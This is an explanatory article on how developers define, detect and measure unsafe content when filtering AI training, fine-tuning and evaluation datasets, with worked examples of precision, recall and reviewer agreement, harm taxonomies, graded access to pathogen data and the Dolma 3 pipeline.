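# Filtering unsafe and inappropriate content from AI datasets: criteria, methods, measurement and records

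## What is filtered out of AI datasets, and why?

Filtering, in AI development, means deciding which items to keep in a dataset and which to remove. Language models learn from datasets of text, and image generators learn from captioned pictures. Much of this material comes from the open web, which includes racist abuse, weapons recipes and leaked personal records, so developers filter it before use. A filter is any rule or model that determines whether an item stays, from a crude list of banned words to a second AI model that checks every page. Each filter should be based on an exclusion criterion, a written rule that specifies which items must be removed, for which use and why. Outsiders often cannot tell whether such a criterion exists. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found no mention of a strategy against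 harmful text for ten of the models they list, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3.

The word "filter" can also refer to a safeguard on a model already in use. A company that runs a chatbot can place a classifier, called a guardrail model, between the user and the chatbot's model to check each request and answer and block the bad ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats curating training data as part of building a safer model, and screening inputs and outputs as part of controlling a model in use. A guardrail does not remove what the model has learned, and it works only while traffic passes through it. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, can run it without a guardrail. Filtering a dataset changes what the model learns in the first place, so a developer who gets it wrong may have to train again. The same classifier can do both jobs,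 which is one reason people confuse them.

### The datasets, in the order a developer meets them

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes an open-weight language model pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Unsafe content enters a corpus of that size through the web crawl, without anyone selecting it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that researchers have found harmful, toxic, abusive and even illegal content in common pretraining datasets; LAION-5B, a public image dataset, went offline after a researcher found child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in it. If such content stays, the model can learn both its facts and its style. Beam's developers removed sexual content and scrubbed sensitive personal data, but left detection tailored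 to individual harms to future work.

Fine-tuning is later training on a smaller, chosen dataset, and unsafe content gets into these datasets in two ways. Some of it comes from users. WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and OpenAI's models, has a full version and a cleaned version of about 838,000 conversations, which leaves out any that either of two automatic tools flagged as toxic. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) starts from the cleaned version to train a model that imitates users. Developers include the rest on purpose, because a model learns to refuse dangerous requests from examples of them. Safety-related items make up 1.6% of one of Reflection AI's fine-tuning sets. They are a mixture of plainly harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts built to get around a refusal) and innocent requests that merely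 look harmful. Deleting every harmful-looking prompt would remove the examples the model needs, so the company filters the answers, using a language model to discard those that comply with harmful requests or refuse harmless ones.

Preference data is a form of fine-tuning data in which each item holds two answers and a judgement about which is better. Training pushes the model towards the preferred one. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) point out that safety preference data contains toxic text by design, unlike a web corpus, which may contain it by accident. The toxic text does damage when a harmful answer is labelled as the preferred one. They audited a widely used dataset from the AI company Anthropic, for which paid workers provoked a model into bad behaviour and then compared its answers. In 43.7% of the sampled conversations labelled as the "harmless"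 choice, the chosen answer was harmful, and the workers had picked it because the alternative was worse. *Elephant in the Room* (2024) quotes one such preferred reply from the same data: "I think you need to get a new mom."

Evaluation sets, which test a finished or half-finished model, also need unsafe content. For example, testing whether a model refuses to help with crimes requires prompts that ask for such help. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) introduces DiagSafe, a test set with jailbreak-style attacks and prompts on child exploitation, weapons and controlled substances. Language models generated all of it, so it contains no real person's messages, and its terms forbid using it to train models to produce harm. If test items leak into training data, which is called contamination, the model may have seen the questions before the test, and its scores become unreliable. A developer who keeps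 unsafe items for testing therefore holds them in a protected test set, separate from the training data and with restricted access.

Auxiliary datasets support a model without being its main training or test data. They include the examples used to train safety classifiers. The training set in *DT-Guard* (2026), a paper on a guardrail model, has 317,134 unsafe items (39% of the total), 450,000 safe items and 44,763 borderline ones. Without the unsafe items, the classifier could not learn what to flag. Auxiliary datasets also include red-team prompts, which testers write to make a model misbehave. Developers often use the successful prompts in the next round of safety training. If these prompts leak into an ordinary training set together with the answers they drew out, they teach the model to comply with such requests.

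Retrieval documents are easier to overlook. Many AI systems look up documents in response to a question and give them to the model before it answers. The model does not train on these documents, but it can repeat them, and ordinary reference works contain some dangerous answers. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025) examined documents retrieved from Wikipedia for a set of queries and found that 5.3% of the document sets contained a harmful answer to the query. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) also treats retrieval as a safety risk, even when the source is relatively "safe". A developer who removes a topic from the pretraining corpus partly undoes that filtering by connecting the model to a library that covers the topic.

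### Reasons for removal

Developers have the least discretion over illegal content. Possessing CSAM is a crime in most countries whatever the holder intends, so developers have to exclude it even if a model might benefit from it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists CSAM and bioweapon protocols as material that no developer gains from having, and therefore proposes that competing developers share their filters for it.

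Dangerous knowledge is harder to write a filtering rule for, because the item may be lawful, polite and useful. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, reasoning that a model trained on it could help people with only basic technical training. But much of the relevant science is dual-use. BlueDot Impact, which teaches courses on AI safety, gives the example of virology, where the same facts could help someone design a vaccine or a new pathogen. Images raise a similar problem. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of image models that can make sexual deepfakes of people who never consented, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* links that ability to training on pictures of nudity, which need not be offensive in themselves.

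Abusive text, by contrast, may contain no useful information, but a language model imitates the text it is trained on. *Dolma* (2024), the paper behind an open pretraining corpus of three trillion tokens, gives the usual rationale that developers filter toxic web text to make toxic output less likely. A filter built for insults will pass a calmly written nerve-agent protocol, and a filter built for weapons chemistry will pass insults, so a developer worried about both needs both filters.

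Private data is also filtered out, because models can memorise a detail from a single example. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) recounts how researchers have extracted names, social security numbers and contact details from GPT-2 and ChatGPT. A leaked phone number is often just a few characters on an otherwise harmless page.

Developers remove some content because it does not suit the product's users. The pipeline in *JT-Safe* (2025) estimates which audience each document suits best from its subject and reading level. Its safety filter removes politics and advertising as well as pornography and illegal material. Few people would call an advertisement dangerous. Such a criterion depends on the product and its market, and another developer could reasonably drop it.

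The last reason for filtering is to protect the labellers and reviewers who have to look at the data. In an AFP report carried by CTV News, the Kenyan labeller Ephantus Kanyugi described spending whole days on images of corpses and crime scenes, zooming in to outline the wounds, with no mental health support. GIZ (2026), the German development agency, links repeated exposure to violent or abusive material with anxiety, depression, insomnia and symptoms consistent with post-traumatic stress. Equidem's *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025) draws on interviews with 113 data labellers and content moderators in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines and reports severe psychological harm among them. Removing graphic items early spares everyone who handles the data later from seeing them, though someone may still have to check the filter.

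Some reasons for filtering can apply to an item while others do not. A newspaper report of a massacre that names the survivors is legal, abuses no one and does not teach anyone to build a weapon. However, it contains personal data, it is unsuitable for a children's reading app, and a labeller who has already read fifty like it that day may need a break. Whether it is "unsafe" therefore depends on the purpose of the filtering.

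### What can happen to an item

Deletion is only one of the treatments on offer.

- **Delete:** the developer takes the whole item out of the dataset.
- **Set aside:** the item moves to separate storage under restricted access, usually for testing or for training a classifier.
- **Mask:** the developer blanks out or replaces the harmful part, such as a phone number, and keeps the rest.
- **Label:** the item stays, with a marker attached that tells the model, or a later user of the dataset, what kind of content follows.
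- **Rewrite:** a person or a model rephrases the item so that the information survives in a safer form.

The reason for filtering content limits how a developer can handle it. Illegal images must be removed, and a developer cannot keep even a few for tests. Masking suits private data. Labelling may suit abuse, because a model can benefit from recognising what it should avoid. BlueDot Impact similarly suggests that a model that has seen some misinformation may be better at spotting it. But labelling does little about dangerous knowledge. Chen and colleagues object that a model trained on labelled text still learns the content, so a jailbreak might bring it out. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) rewrites harmful passages to avoid losing history and science along with the harm, and generates versions that explain what is wrong with the originals.

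### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most large filters use a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories. It gives each item a score, here between 0 and 1, and a higher score means the item looks more like what the exclusion criterion covers. The developer picks a threshold, and the filter either removes each item that scores at or above it or sends the item to a human reviewer. Suppose a dataset has 100 items, and a careful reader has already found that ten of them meet the criterion.

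| Classifier score | Items | Meet the criterion | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and above | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.70 to 0.89 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.40 to 0.69 | 18 | 1 | 17 |
| Below 0.40 | 70 | 1 | 69 |
| **All** | **100** | **10** | **90** |

With the threshold at 0.70, the filter removes the twelve items in the top two rows. Eight of them meet the criterion. The other four are acceptable, which makes them false positives. Two items in lower rows meet the criterion but stay in the dataset, and these are misses. Precision is the share of removed items that meet the criterion, 8 out of 12, or 67%. Recall is the share of items meeting the criterion that the filter removes, 8 out of 10, or 80%.

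Changing the threshold trades precision against recall. At 0.90, precision rises to 100% and recall drops to 50%. At 0.40, the filter catches nine of the ten items it should remove but also flags 21 others, so precision falls to 30%. Accuracy would be a poor guide here because a filter that removed nothing would still classify 90 of every 100 items correctly.

A filter can set its threshold by rank instead of at a fixed score. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open multilingual language model, describes a filter that removes the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each of nine languages. Because this share is the same however toxic a language's web pages are, the number of documents removed doesn't show how much toxic text there was.

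Precision can be very low in practice. In a letter answering a US senator's questions, Amazon (2026) wrote that in 2025 it had flagged 1,098,047 items of possible CSAM in public web data meant for training. Human review confirmed 4,376, a precision of 0.4%. Removing a million harmless items from a web-scale dataset may have little effect on a model. But Amazon had also reported every flagged item to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US body that receives such reports, and had to retract nearly all of the reports. The letter includes no figure for recall, which depends on how many items the scan missed. At that scale, developers can only estimate that number from samples.

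All of this assumes that somebody knows which items meet the criterion, but people disagree about that. Cohen's kappa measures how much more two reviewers agree than they would by chance. For example, two reviewers, A and B, might judge the same 100 items.

| | B: remove | B: keep | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: remove** | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| **A: keep** | 6 | 84 | 90 |
| **Total** | 12 | 88 | 100 |

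They agree on 90 items, which sounds good. But both keep most things, so they would agree often even if each decided at random at their usual rate. The chance that both say "remove" is 0.10 × 0.12 = 0.012, and the chance that both say "keep" is 0.90 × 0.88 = 0.792, which makes 0.804 in all. Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the most there could have been:

κ = (0.90 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804) ≈ 0.49

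A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A dataset can record disagreement, as *DT-Guard* does by labelling an item "borderline" when the verdicts on it split two to one. Otherwise the choice of rater affects every other number. If A's decisions in the table count as the truth and B is treated as the filter, B's precision is 50% and its recall is 60%. With the roles reversed, A's precision is 60% and its recall is 50%.

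## How is "unsafe" defined for a particular use?

Reviewers often disagree about an item because no written rule settles it. Given the instruction "Remove self-harm content", one reviewer will delete *Romeo and Juliet* and another will keep it. Turning a concern such as self-harm into an exclusion criterion takes six decisions. Suppose a developer is collecting fine-tuning data for a homework helper used by teenagers.

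1. **Name the use and its users.** The helper answers questions about school subjects. Its users are 13 to 17, they are often alone with it, and some of them are unwell.
2. **Name the harm.** A student could learn a method of self-harm or find encouragement to try one. Learning that suicide exists is a different matter, and a criterion that confuses the two will remove a good part of the literature syllabus.
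3. **Set the boundary with examples on both sides.** A post that praises extreme fasting goes, and a clinic's guide to eating disorders stays. Examples close to the line help most. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, present a chatbot safety test from MLCommons, a nonprofit that builds AI benchmarks. Under its self-harm rule a chatbot may endorse smoking or extreme sports, because injury isn't the aim, but it may not endorse disordered eating.
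4. **Choose the unit.** The filter can judge a site, a document, a passage or an image. Blocking a whole support forum is cheap but loses the good advice along with the bad. Judging passages saves more text, but it can cut a sentence off from the context that explains it.
5. **Set the default for doubtful cases.** Ghosh and colleagues have annotators lean towards "benign" when content is ambiguous, and flag it for another review when they cannot decide. The homework helper could reasonably do the opposite, since one lost page costs it little.
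6. **Fix a version and an owner.** The criterion will change when reviewers meet cases that nobody foresaw. A version number ties each removal to the wording in force at the time. The owner is the person who rules on the next hard case.

### Borrowing a harm taxonomy

Several groups have published harm taxonomies, lists of defined categories of unsafe content, which a developer can use instead of inventing categories. These taxonomies differ more than their headings suggest. Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, the documentation for a guardrail model, lists fourteen categories. Thirteen come from an early MLCommons list, and Meta added one for attacks that misuse a chatbot's ability to run code. The categories are separate from Meta's acceptable use policy for its models, which also forbids spam and military uses.

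The AILuminate test uses a later MLCommons list of twelve hazards, grouped as physical, nonphysical or contextual. Developers can switch off the contextual hazards, which are sexual content and specialised advice, where they do no harm. The Llama Guard 3 and AILuminate lists derive from the same earlier list, but they are not interchangeable. Llama Guard 3 counts prostitution among sex-related crimes, while AILuminate's examples leave it out. Llama Guard 3 also treats specialised medical advice as a violation, whereas AILuminate allows it with a disclaimer.

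*SALAD-Bench* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) uses a much finer taxonomy for its test questions, with six domains, 16 tasks and 66 categories. It covers misinformation and manipulation more broadly than the MLCommons lists do. The guardrail models in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) use nine categories and three levels of severity. The middle level, "controversial", sits between "safe" and "unsafe" and is for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or the application.

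| Taxonomy | Structure | Distinctive feature | Difficulty when filtering documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 14 categories | Code interpreter abuse | "Specialized advice" would catch medical textbooks |
| AILuminate (Ghosh and colleagues) | 12 hazards in 3 groups | Contextual hazards that a developer can switch off | Some rules depend on disclaimers, which many reference works lack |
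| SALAD-Bench (Li and colleagues) | 6 domains, 16 tasks, 66 categories | Manipulation and socioeconomic harms | "Debatable trade affairs" could cover ordinary business news |
| Qwen3Guard (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*) | 9 categories, 3 severity levels | The "controversial" label | No separate category for child sexual exploitation |

The difficulties in the last column arise mostly because the people who wrote these lists had chatbots in mind. Most of the definitions describe what a chatbot should not answer, but a pretraining corpus normally includes some of that material, such as medical advice. Intellectual property is an even worse fit. Llama Guard 3's category covers any answer that may violate someone's rights, and a developer who applied that definition to web pages could exclude nearly all of them. It makes sense to use the category names as a checklist and write new boundaries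 for documents.

Qwen3Guard's extra label, "controversial", gives developers only limited help with doubtful cases because of how it was produced. The Qwen team trained pairs of models on different mixtures of safe and unsafe examples, so that one model in each pair flagged content more readily than the other. The team applied the label when the two models classified an item differently, and these items need not be the ones that people disagree about.

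A user can run the finished model in strict mode, which counts controversial items as unsafe, or in loose mode, which counts them as safe. Which mode scores better depends on the test set, because the sets use different thresholds for "unsafe". On the Aegis test prompts, the largest model's F1, a score that combines precision and recall, is 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On ToxicChat, it is 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. The report's headline average of 90.0 uses the better mode for each test set, but a developer with unlabelled data cannot choose the mode this way.

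Some newer guardrail models let users write their own categories instead of relying on a fixed list. *TRACE* (2026) compares guardrail models and includes some that do this, such as *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), but no version of Llama Guard in the comparison does. *SingGuard* (2026) has a default taxonomy of eight dimensions, 27 categories and more than 80 risk types, which an operator can narrow, extend or replace without retraining the model. Llama Guard 4, from 2025, still uses the MLCommons categories plus code interpreter abuse, according to NVIDIA, which hosts the model. MLCommons has also kept its twelve hazards.

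With such a model, the developer's written criterion becomes part of the filter, so vague wording in it leads to filtering errors. Researchers have begun to test how well models apply written policies. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) trains an image classifier under one policy and tests it under others it has not seen. *SafePyramid* (2026) requires a guardrail to name every rule that a conversation breaks, instead of answering "safe" or "unsafe". A dataset developer could use the same output to record why each item was removed.

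### Text about a harm and text that does harm

A category such as "hate" or "self-harm" names a subject, and most writing on these subjects is by people who oppose, report on, study or treat them. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) therefore sorts web pages into three levels for each of five harms: hate and violence, ideological harm (such as misinformation), sexual content, illegal activities and self-inflicted harm. A *safe* page has nothing to do with the harm. A *topical* page discusses it, as a tutorial on ethical hacking or an investigation of a conspiracy theory does. A *toxic* page promotes the harm or helps someone commit it, for example with a detailed guide to fraud.

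The Microsoft researchers applied this scheme to a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. Common Crawl is a largely unfiltered copy of the web. Other developers had already cleaned C4 and FineWeb, partly with lists of banned words.

| Source | Toxic | Topical | Toxic sexual content | Toxic hate and violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 3.4% | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 6.8% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
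| FineWeb | 3.9% | 10.6% | 0.9% | 0.3% |

In FineWeb, topical pages outnumber toxic ones by nearly three to one. Removing every page on these five subjects would cut up to 14.5% of the corpus, mostly pages that only discuss them. The table also suggests that the earlier cleaning was effective mainly against pornography. The share of hateful pages is no lower in the cleaned corpora than in the raw crawl, perhaps because hateful text can be written without banned words.

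These percentages are estimates, because a language model, GPT-4o, sorted the pages from written instructions. Mendu and colleagues checked it against 491 pages that two experienced reviewers had labelled. For toxic pages overall, its precision was 87% and its recall was 79%. Toxic pages were far more common in that test set than on the web, so precision on ordinary web pages is probably lower. For hate and violence, precision was 73% and recall was 61%, the second-lowest recall among the five harms. The researchers traced the weaker results to what they call reporting pages, which relay one party's hateful statement about another without endorsing it. They then trained a small classifier, HarmFormer, on GPT-4o's labels, and most of its false positives were also reporting pages.

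The case for keeping topical pages is plausible, but Mendu and colleagues did not test it, leaving training a model on the sorted data for future work. They did give six existing models the openings of web passages to continue. The models produced toxic text 76% of the time when the opening was toxic, and 12% of the time when it was safe or topical. This experiment tested the effect of prompts, and topical pages could have a different effect in training.

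Their scheme also depends heavily on the writer's intent, which is a poor guide to dangerous knowledge. A chemist who publishes a synthesis route for a nerve agent may intend no harm. Ghosh and colleagues' test covers this case because it treats an answer as unacceptable if it would "enable, encourage, or endorse" the harm, whatever its tone. They allow general information that anyone could look up, but not obscure details or scattered facts assembled into a plan. Each category in a criterion needs its own boundary, and for child sexual exploitation they draw it earlier, so that even a description of abuse is unacceptable.

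### One news report, three datasets

Suppose a newspaper article about a political rally quotes two sentences in which the speaker compares an ethnic minority to vermin, then describes the protests that followed. Three developers find the article in their data.

The first is building a reading tutor, which picks passages for children of seven to ten to read aloud. The harm is that a child has to read out the insult, possibly one aimed at her own family, with no adult there to explain it. Quotation marks are not much protection at that age. The criterion could read:

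> Remove any passage that demeans people for their race, religion or another personal characteristic, even in a quotation. Keep passages that describe racism without repeating insults, such as a story about a school that turned a child away. Judge each passage, and remove it if you are in doubt.

The developer would remove the quoted sentences and probably the rest of the article too, since it makes little sense without them. But the instruction to keep descriptions of racism matters, because without it the developer would also remove material about Rosa Parks from the tutor's data.

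The second developer is assembling a general pretraining corpus. The harm in this case would be the model producing racist abuse unprompted, and its users include adults who want to know what politicians have said.

> Remove documents whose main purpose is to promote hatred of people because of a personal characteristic. Keep news, history, fiction and criticism that quote such material. Judge each document as a whole, and keep it when in doubt.

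An article reporting on a party's hateful speech stays in the dataset. Ghosh and colleagues similarly allow chatbots to discuss hateful views from history in order to educate. A transcript of the same speech would be removed if it appeared above a donation button on the party's own website, but kept if it appeared in a university's archive of political speeches. A filter that uses only the text therefore cannot always make the right decision.

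The third developer is training a hate-speech detector, so they need racist text in the dataset. The harm to avoid is a detector that misses abuse or silences people who report it.

Hateful passages and documents that quote them stay in the dataset unless a reviewer cannot tell from an item who is speaking and for what purpose. Reviewers judge each passage together with its document, but label the quoted words and the document separately. A reviewer who is in doubt asks a second reviewer before removing anything.

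The developer keeps the article, labeling the quotation "hateful" and the whole article "reporting". Classifiers like HarmFormer make mistakes on reporting pages, so this article may be more useful to the developer than another page of plain abuse.

### Graded access to scientific data

All three criteria lead to a decision to keep or remove data. Neither option is satisfactory for some dual-use data, such as measurements of how a virus evades the immune system. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), with stricter access conditions at each higher level.

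| Level | What an AI system could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Open, with optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus) | Managed access, with activity logs and download limits |
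| BDL-2 | How viruses with the potential to cause animal pandemics cross between species, persist in the environment or escape detection | Users prove their identity and hold a hardware key |
| BDL-3 | What makes viruses that infect humans spread, cause severe disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Approval of each use, inside a trusted research environment |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity than known natural strains | Screening in advance, inside a trusted research environment |

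A trusted research environment is a secure computing facility. Approved researchers run their code on the data inside it, and only results that pass a check can leave. If someone trains a model there on the most hazardous data, the model's parameters may have to stay inside too.

The levels depend on what a model could learn from the data, so data on a single virus can fall into several levels. A bare genetic sequence may be BDL-1, while the same sequence annotated with its effect on transmission may be BDL-3. Lawfare, in an interview with two of the proposal's authors, says that this sorting by capability instead of by pathogen still needs to be worked out. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that models need annotated data to acquire the worrying capabilities, but acknowledge that some models already predict from sequences alone how well a virus will thrive. If that approach generalises, much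 of the data now in BDL-1 would belong in a higher level.

Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed the framework. According to the paper itself, they endorsed only data controls in general. The proposal is also limited to newly created data, so developers would still have to filter what is already on the web. They could still use the idea by keeping data at the restricted levels out of a general model and training a specialised model on it in a closed environment.

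### Who decides, and what removal costs

Bloomfield and colleagues propose that the US government create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in biology, AI, security, law and ethics, to write the rules so that individual developers don't have to make these judgements alone. Committees at the National Institutes of Health, the US medical research agency, can take months to answer requests for human genetic data, and scientists have complained that some of the decisions look arbitrary, so the proposal would give researchers guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal. None of this exists yet. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* finds that the United States has no single federal law on biosafety and biosecurity. The main enforceable penalties come from a programme for listed agents and toxins.

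For most other content, the company building the model decides what counts as unsafe. This has advantages, since the company knows the use, can correct a bad rule within a day and has to answer for the product. But its own interests can influence its decisions. One of Qwen3Guard's categories is "politically sensitive topics", which the report defines as deliberate and demonstrable falsehoods about government actions, historical events or public figures. Applying that category requires deciding what is false, and a company that depends on a government's goodwill is badly placed to judge claims about that government.

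*YuFeng-XGuard* adopted an outside taxonomy because an in-house one might have introduced biases, but an outside taxonomy can also reflect the biases of the people who wrote it. The AILuminate working group, for example, was open to anyone but consisted mainly of researchers and engineers, and its standard treats every country alike. Mendu and colleagues admit that their scheme ignores local sensitivities, such as when a page recommending head massages could offend readers in cultures that hold the head sacred.

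People whom the content targets, or whose own writing a filter might remove, can spot things a company's reviewers miss, such as which slurs a community jokingly uses about itself. They also disagree with one another, and whoever picks the representatives strongly influences the answer. Dividing the six decisions seems more sensible than looking for one authority. The law has to settle what nobody may hold, CSAM above all. The developer is best placed to name the use. Affected people should have a strong say in the boundary examples, where their knowledge is most useful. An outside body makes the most sense for material like pathogen data, because a mistake there could kill people who have never used the product.

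Whoever decides should also have to state what would be lost by removing content. Harmful answers lead to complaints and screenshots, but missing pages don't, so a developer who counts only the harm of keeping content will tend to remove more and more. Mendu and colleagues point out that existing tools can misclassify an article on suicide prevention as toxic because it contains the word "self-harm". An easy remedy is to read a sample of the removed items before approving a criterion and write down what the model's users would lose with each one.

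The argument is weaker for the most dangerous data, because a regulator can release a dataset that it withheld by mistake, but, as Axios notes, nobody can recall one from the open web. Delay can also cause harm, though. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how the data levels would have worked in the first days of that pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. This exception would not yet apply in the days before anyone has recognised the outbreak, when a few laboratories hold the first sequences.

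## How do automated filters find unsafe content?

Developers can't apply a criterion written for human readers directly to a billion web pages. They have to turn it into a computation, using one or more of six families of filter. The filters that need the least computation check only a document's web address. Those that need the most run a large language model on the whole text.

### Web addresses and word lists

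The simplest filter looks up a page's domain on a blocklist. Many developers use UT1, a public list that sorts sites into categories. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a German-first language model, used it to drop adult sites, advertising, malware, phishing and fake news. Other filters search the page's address for bad words. *FLUX* (2026), a paper on preparing web data, matches some words anywhere in the address and others only when punctuation sets them apart. On a sample from a 2025 web crawl, the blocklist removed 0.26% of the data and the word filters removed another 0.08%.

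These lookups take very little computation, but they don't use the page's content. A rule that blocks any address containing "sex" would block the websites of Essex and Sussex. Blocking whole sites is also imprecise. The first version of *Dolma* excluded 26,123 Reddit communities, including any in which more than 10% of posts had an adult-content tag, so most posts in an excluded community could be harmless. But a hateful post on an ordinary blogging platform passes because blocklists don't include the platform.

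Word-list filters check a document's text, but they check each word in isolation. The best-known example is the filter used for C4, a corpus that Google researchers made from Common Crawl and described in 2020. They dropped every page containing any word on a public list of obscene terms from the stock-photo company Shutterstock, so the filter removed sex education along with pornography.

The list also missed a good deal of unsafe content. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) checked C4 and found that 0.01% of documents were toxic using a different word list, but 5.75% using a trained classifier. Some of that gap arises because the classifier method counted a document as toxic if any one sentence was, which made long documents more likely to be flagged. But *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025) describes keyword filters in general as having low recall and being easy to evade by rephrasing.

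### Classifiers trained on examples

A bag-of-words classifier learns from labelled examples which words tend to appear in unsafe text. The usual tool is fastText, an open-source program from Facebook's AI researchers. In the simplest version, each word makes a fixed contribution *s*, and the program averages the contributions of all *n* words and converts the average to a score between 0 and 1:

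score = σ((s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Suppose "vermin" contributes +12 and every other word contributes −1. The sentence "Those people are vermin, every one" has six words, so its average is 7/6 and its score is 0.76. "Nobody should call migrants vermin again" is also six words long and gets the same score. fastText can also learn contributions for short word sequences, which helps a little. A 600-word page that uses "vermin" once scores only 0.27, because the other words lower the average.

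Scoring sentences separately avoids that dilution. *Dolma* did this with two fastText classifiers, one for hate and one for sexual content. The classifiers removed 5.5–7.3% of the text at a threshold of 0.4 and 29.1–34.9% at a stricter threshold of 0.0004. Small models trained on the more strictly filtered data generally did better on tests, but the developers chose 0.4 because the stricter threshold would have left too little text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) goes further and filters single tokens.

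A fine-tuned transformer takes word order into account. Transformers, the design behind modern language models, process each word in light of the words around it, so they can give the two "vermin" sentences different scores. Developers take a small pretrained transformer and train it further on labelled examples. It needs far more computation than fastText and can only process text up to a fixed length. Mendu and colleagues found that doubling their classifier's limit from 512 to 1,024 tokens raised its recall from 79% to 81%.

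The training examples matter more than the length limit. Mendu and colleagues also tried HateBERT, which *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) describes as a transformer retrained on posts from Reddit communities banned for abuse. HateBERT caught 29% of toxic web pages of all kinds, and 78% after fine-tuning on web pages that GPT-4o had labelled. GPT-4o also labelled the test pages, so these figures measure agreement with GPT-4o. Even by that measure, their final classifier, HarmFormer, caught 88% of toxic sexual pages but only 44% of pages promoting hate or violence.

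Many toxicity classifiers also share a definition of toxicity. *Dolma* trained its two classifiers on public comments that Jigsaw, a Google unit, released with toxicity labels. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) fine-tuned a transformer on 320,000 examples from Jigsaw's datasets, then checked it against Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity-scoring service. The fine-tuned classifier targets obscenity, threats, insults and identity-based hate.

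### Prompted language models

A developer can instead give a large language model the written criterion and ask it to judge each document against it. This needs few labelled examples, and the developer can change the criterion by editing a paragraph. But the same instructions may not work as well with another model. Mendu and colleagues tuned theirs on GPT-4o, which then found 79% of the toxic pages in their human-labelled test set. With the same instructions, Gemini 2 Flash found 55%, Gemma 2 27B found 23% and a Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek's R1 found 3%. A developer who switches to a cheaper model therefore has to test the filter again.

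The more expensive method also doesn't score best on every measure. On a public set of short texts from OpenAI, the GPT-4o filter had 91% recall and 72% precision, Perspective had 55% recall and 82% precision, and Llama Guard 3 had 81% recall and 56% precision. Chen and colleagues compared several of these families of filters on text about weapons.

Speed matters less when filtering a dataset than in a chatbot, because no user is waiting for an answer. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI, suggests that a developer could use a guardrail model with 1 billion parameters in production and one with 27 billion to clean datasets.

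### Comparing likelihoods under two models

A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text. That makes a different test possible, in which a developer trains one small model on unsafe text and another on ordinary text, then asks which of them predicts a document better:

L(x) = log p_unsafe(x) − log p_ordinary(x)

If a short document has a log probability of −90 under the unsafe model and −100 under the other, L is 10, and the document is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely under the unsafe model. If one document in a thousand is unsafe, Bayes' rule gives odds of about 22 to 1 that this one is. Real models are too badly calibrated for these odds to be reliable, so a developer would divide L by the document's length and choose a threshold using labelled examples.

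The compute required depends on the two models, which can be very small. The typical error is to mistake style for content. If the unsafe examples come from extremist forums, the filter may flag an innocent post full of forum slang and miss an extremist essay written in academic prose.

Likelihood filters are better established for removing badly written or garbled text, the subject of *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025), than for finding unsafe content. Mendu and colleagues mention a 2022 proposal to remove toxic text using perplexity, which measures how poorly a single model predicts a text, but object that perplexity thresholds miss context. Their objection applies to filters that use one model, but adding a second would not obviously solve the problem.

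### A current pipeline: Dolma 3

Dolma 3 is the successor to the 2024 corpus, and researchers were still training on it in November 2026 (*SwaFlow*, 2026). *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), describes how its developers reduced 252.6 billion Common Crawl documents to 38.7 billion.

| Step | What it removes | Documents removed (billions) | Share of the starting pool |
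|---|---|---|---|
| Web address | Addresses with words or fragments on two existing lists | 2.3 | 0.9% |
| Length | Very short and very long documents | 103.4 | 40.4% |
| Symbols | Documents with too few letters and digits | 56.5 | 22.1% |
| Repetition | Documents that repeat themselves | 32.1 | 12.5% |
| Line editing | Documents with little left after boilerplate is cut | 7.1 | 2.8% |
| Language | Documents scoring below 0.65 for English | 6.2 | 2.4% |
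| Sentence rules | Documents with many suspect sentences | 9.3 | 3.7% |

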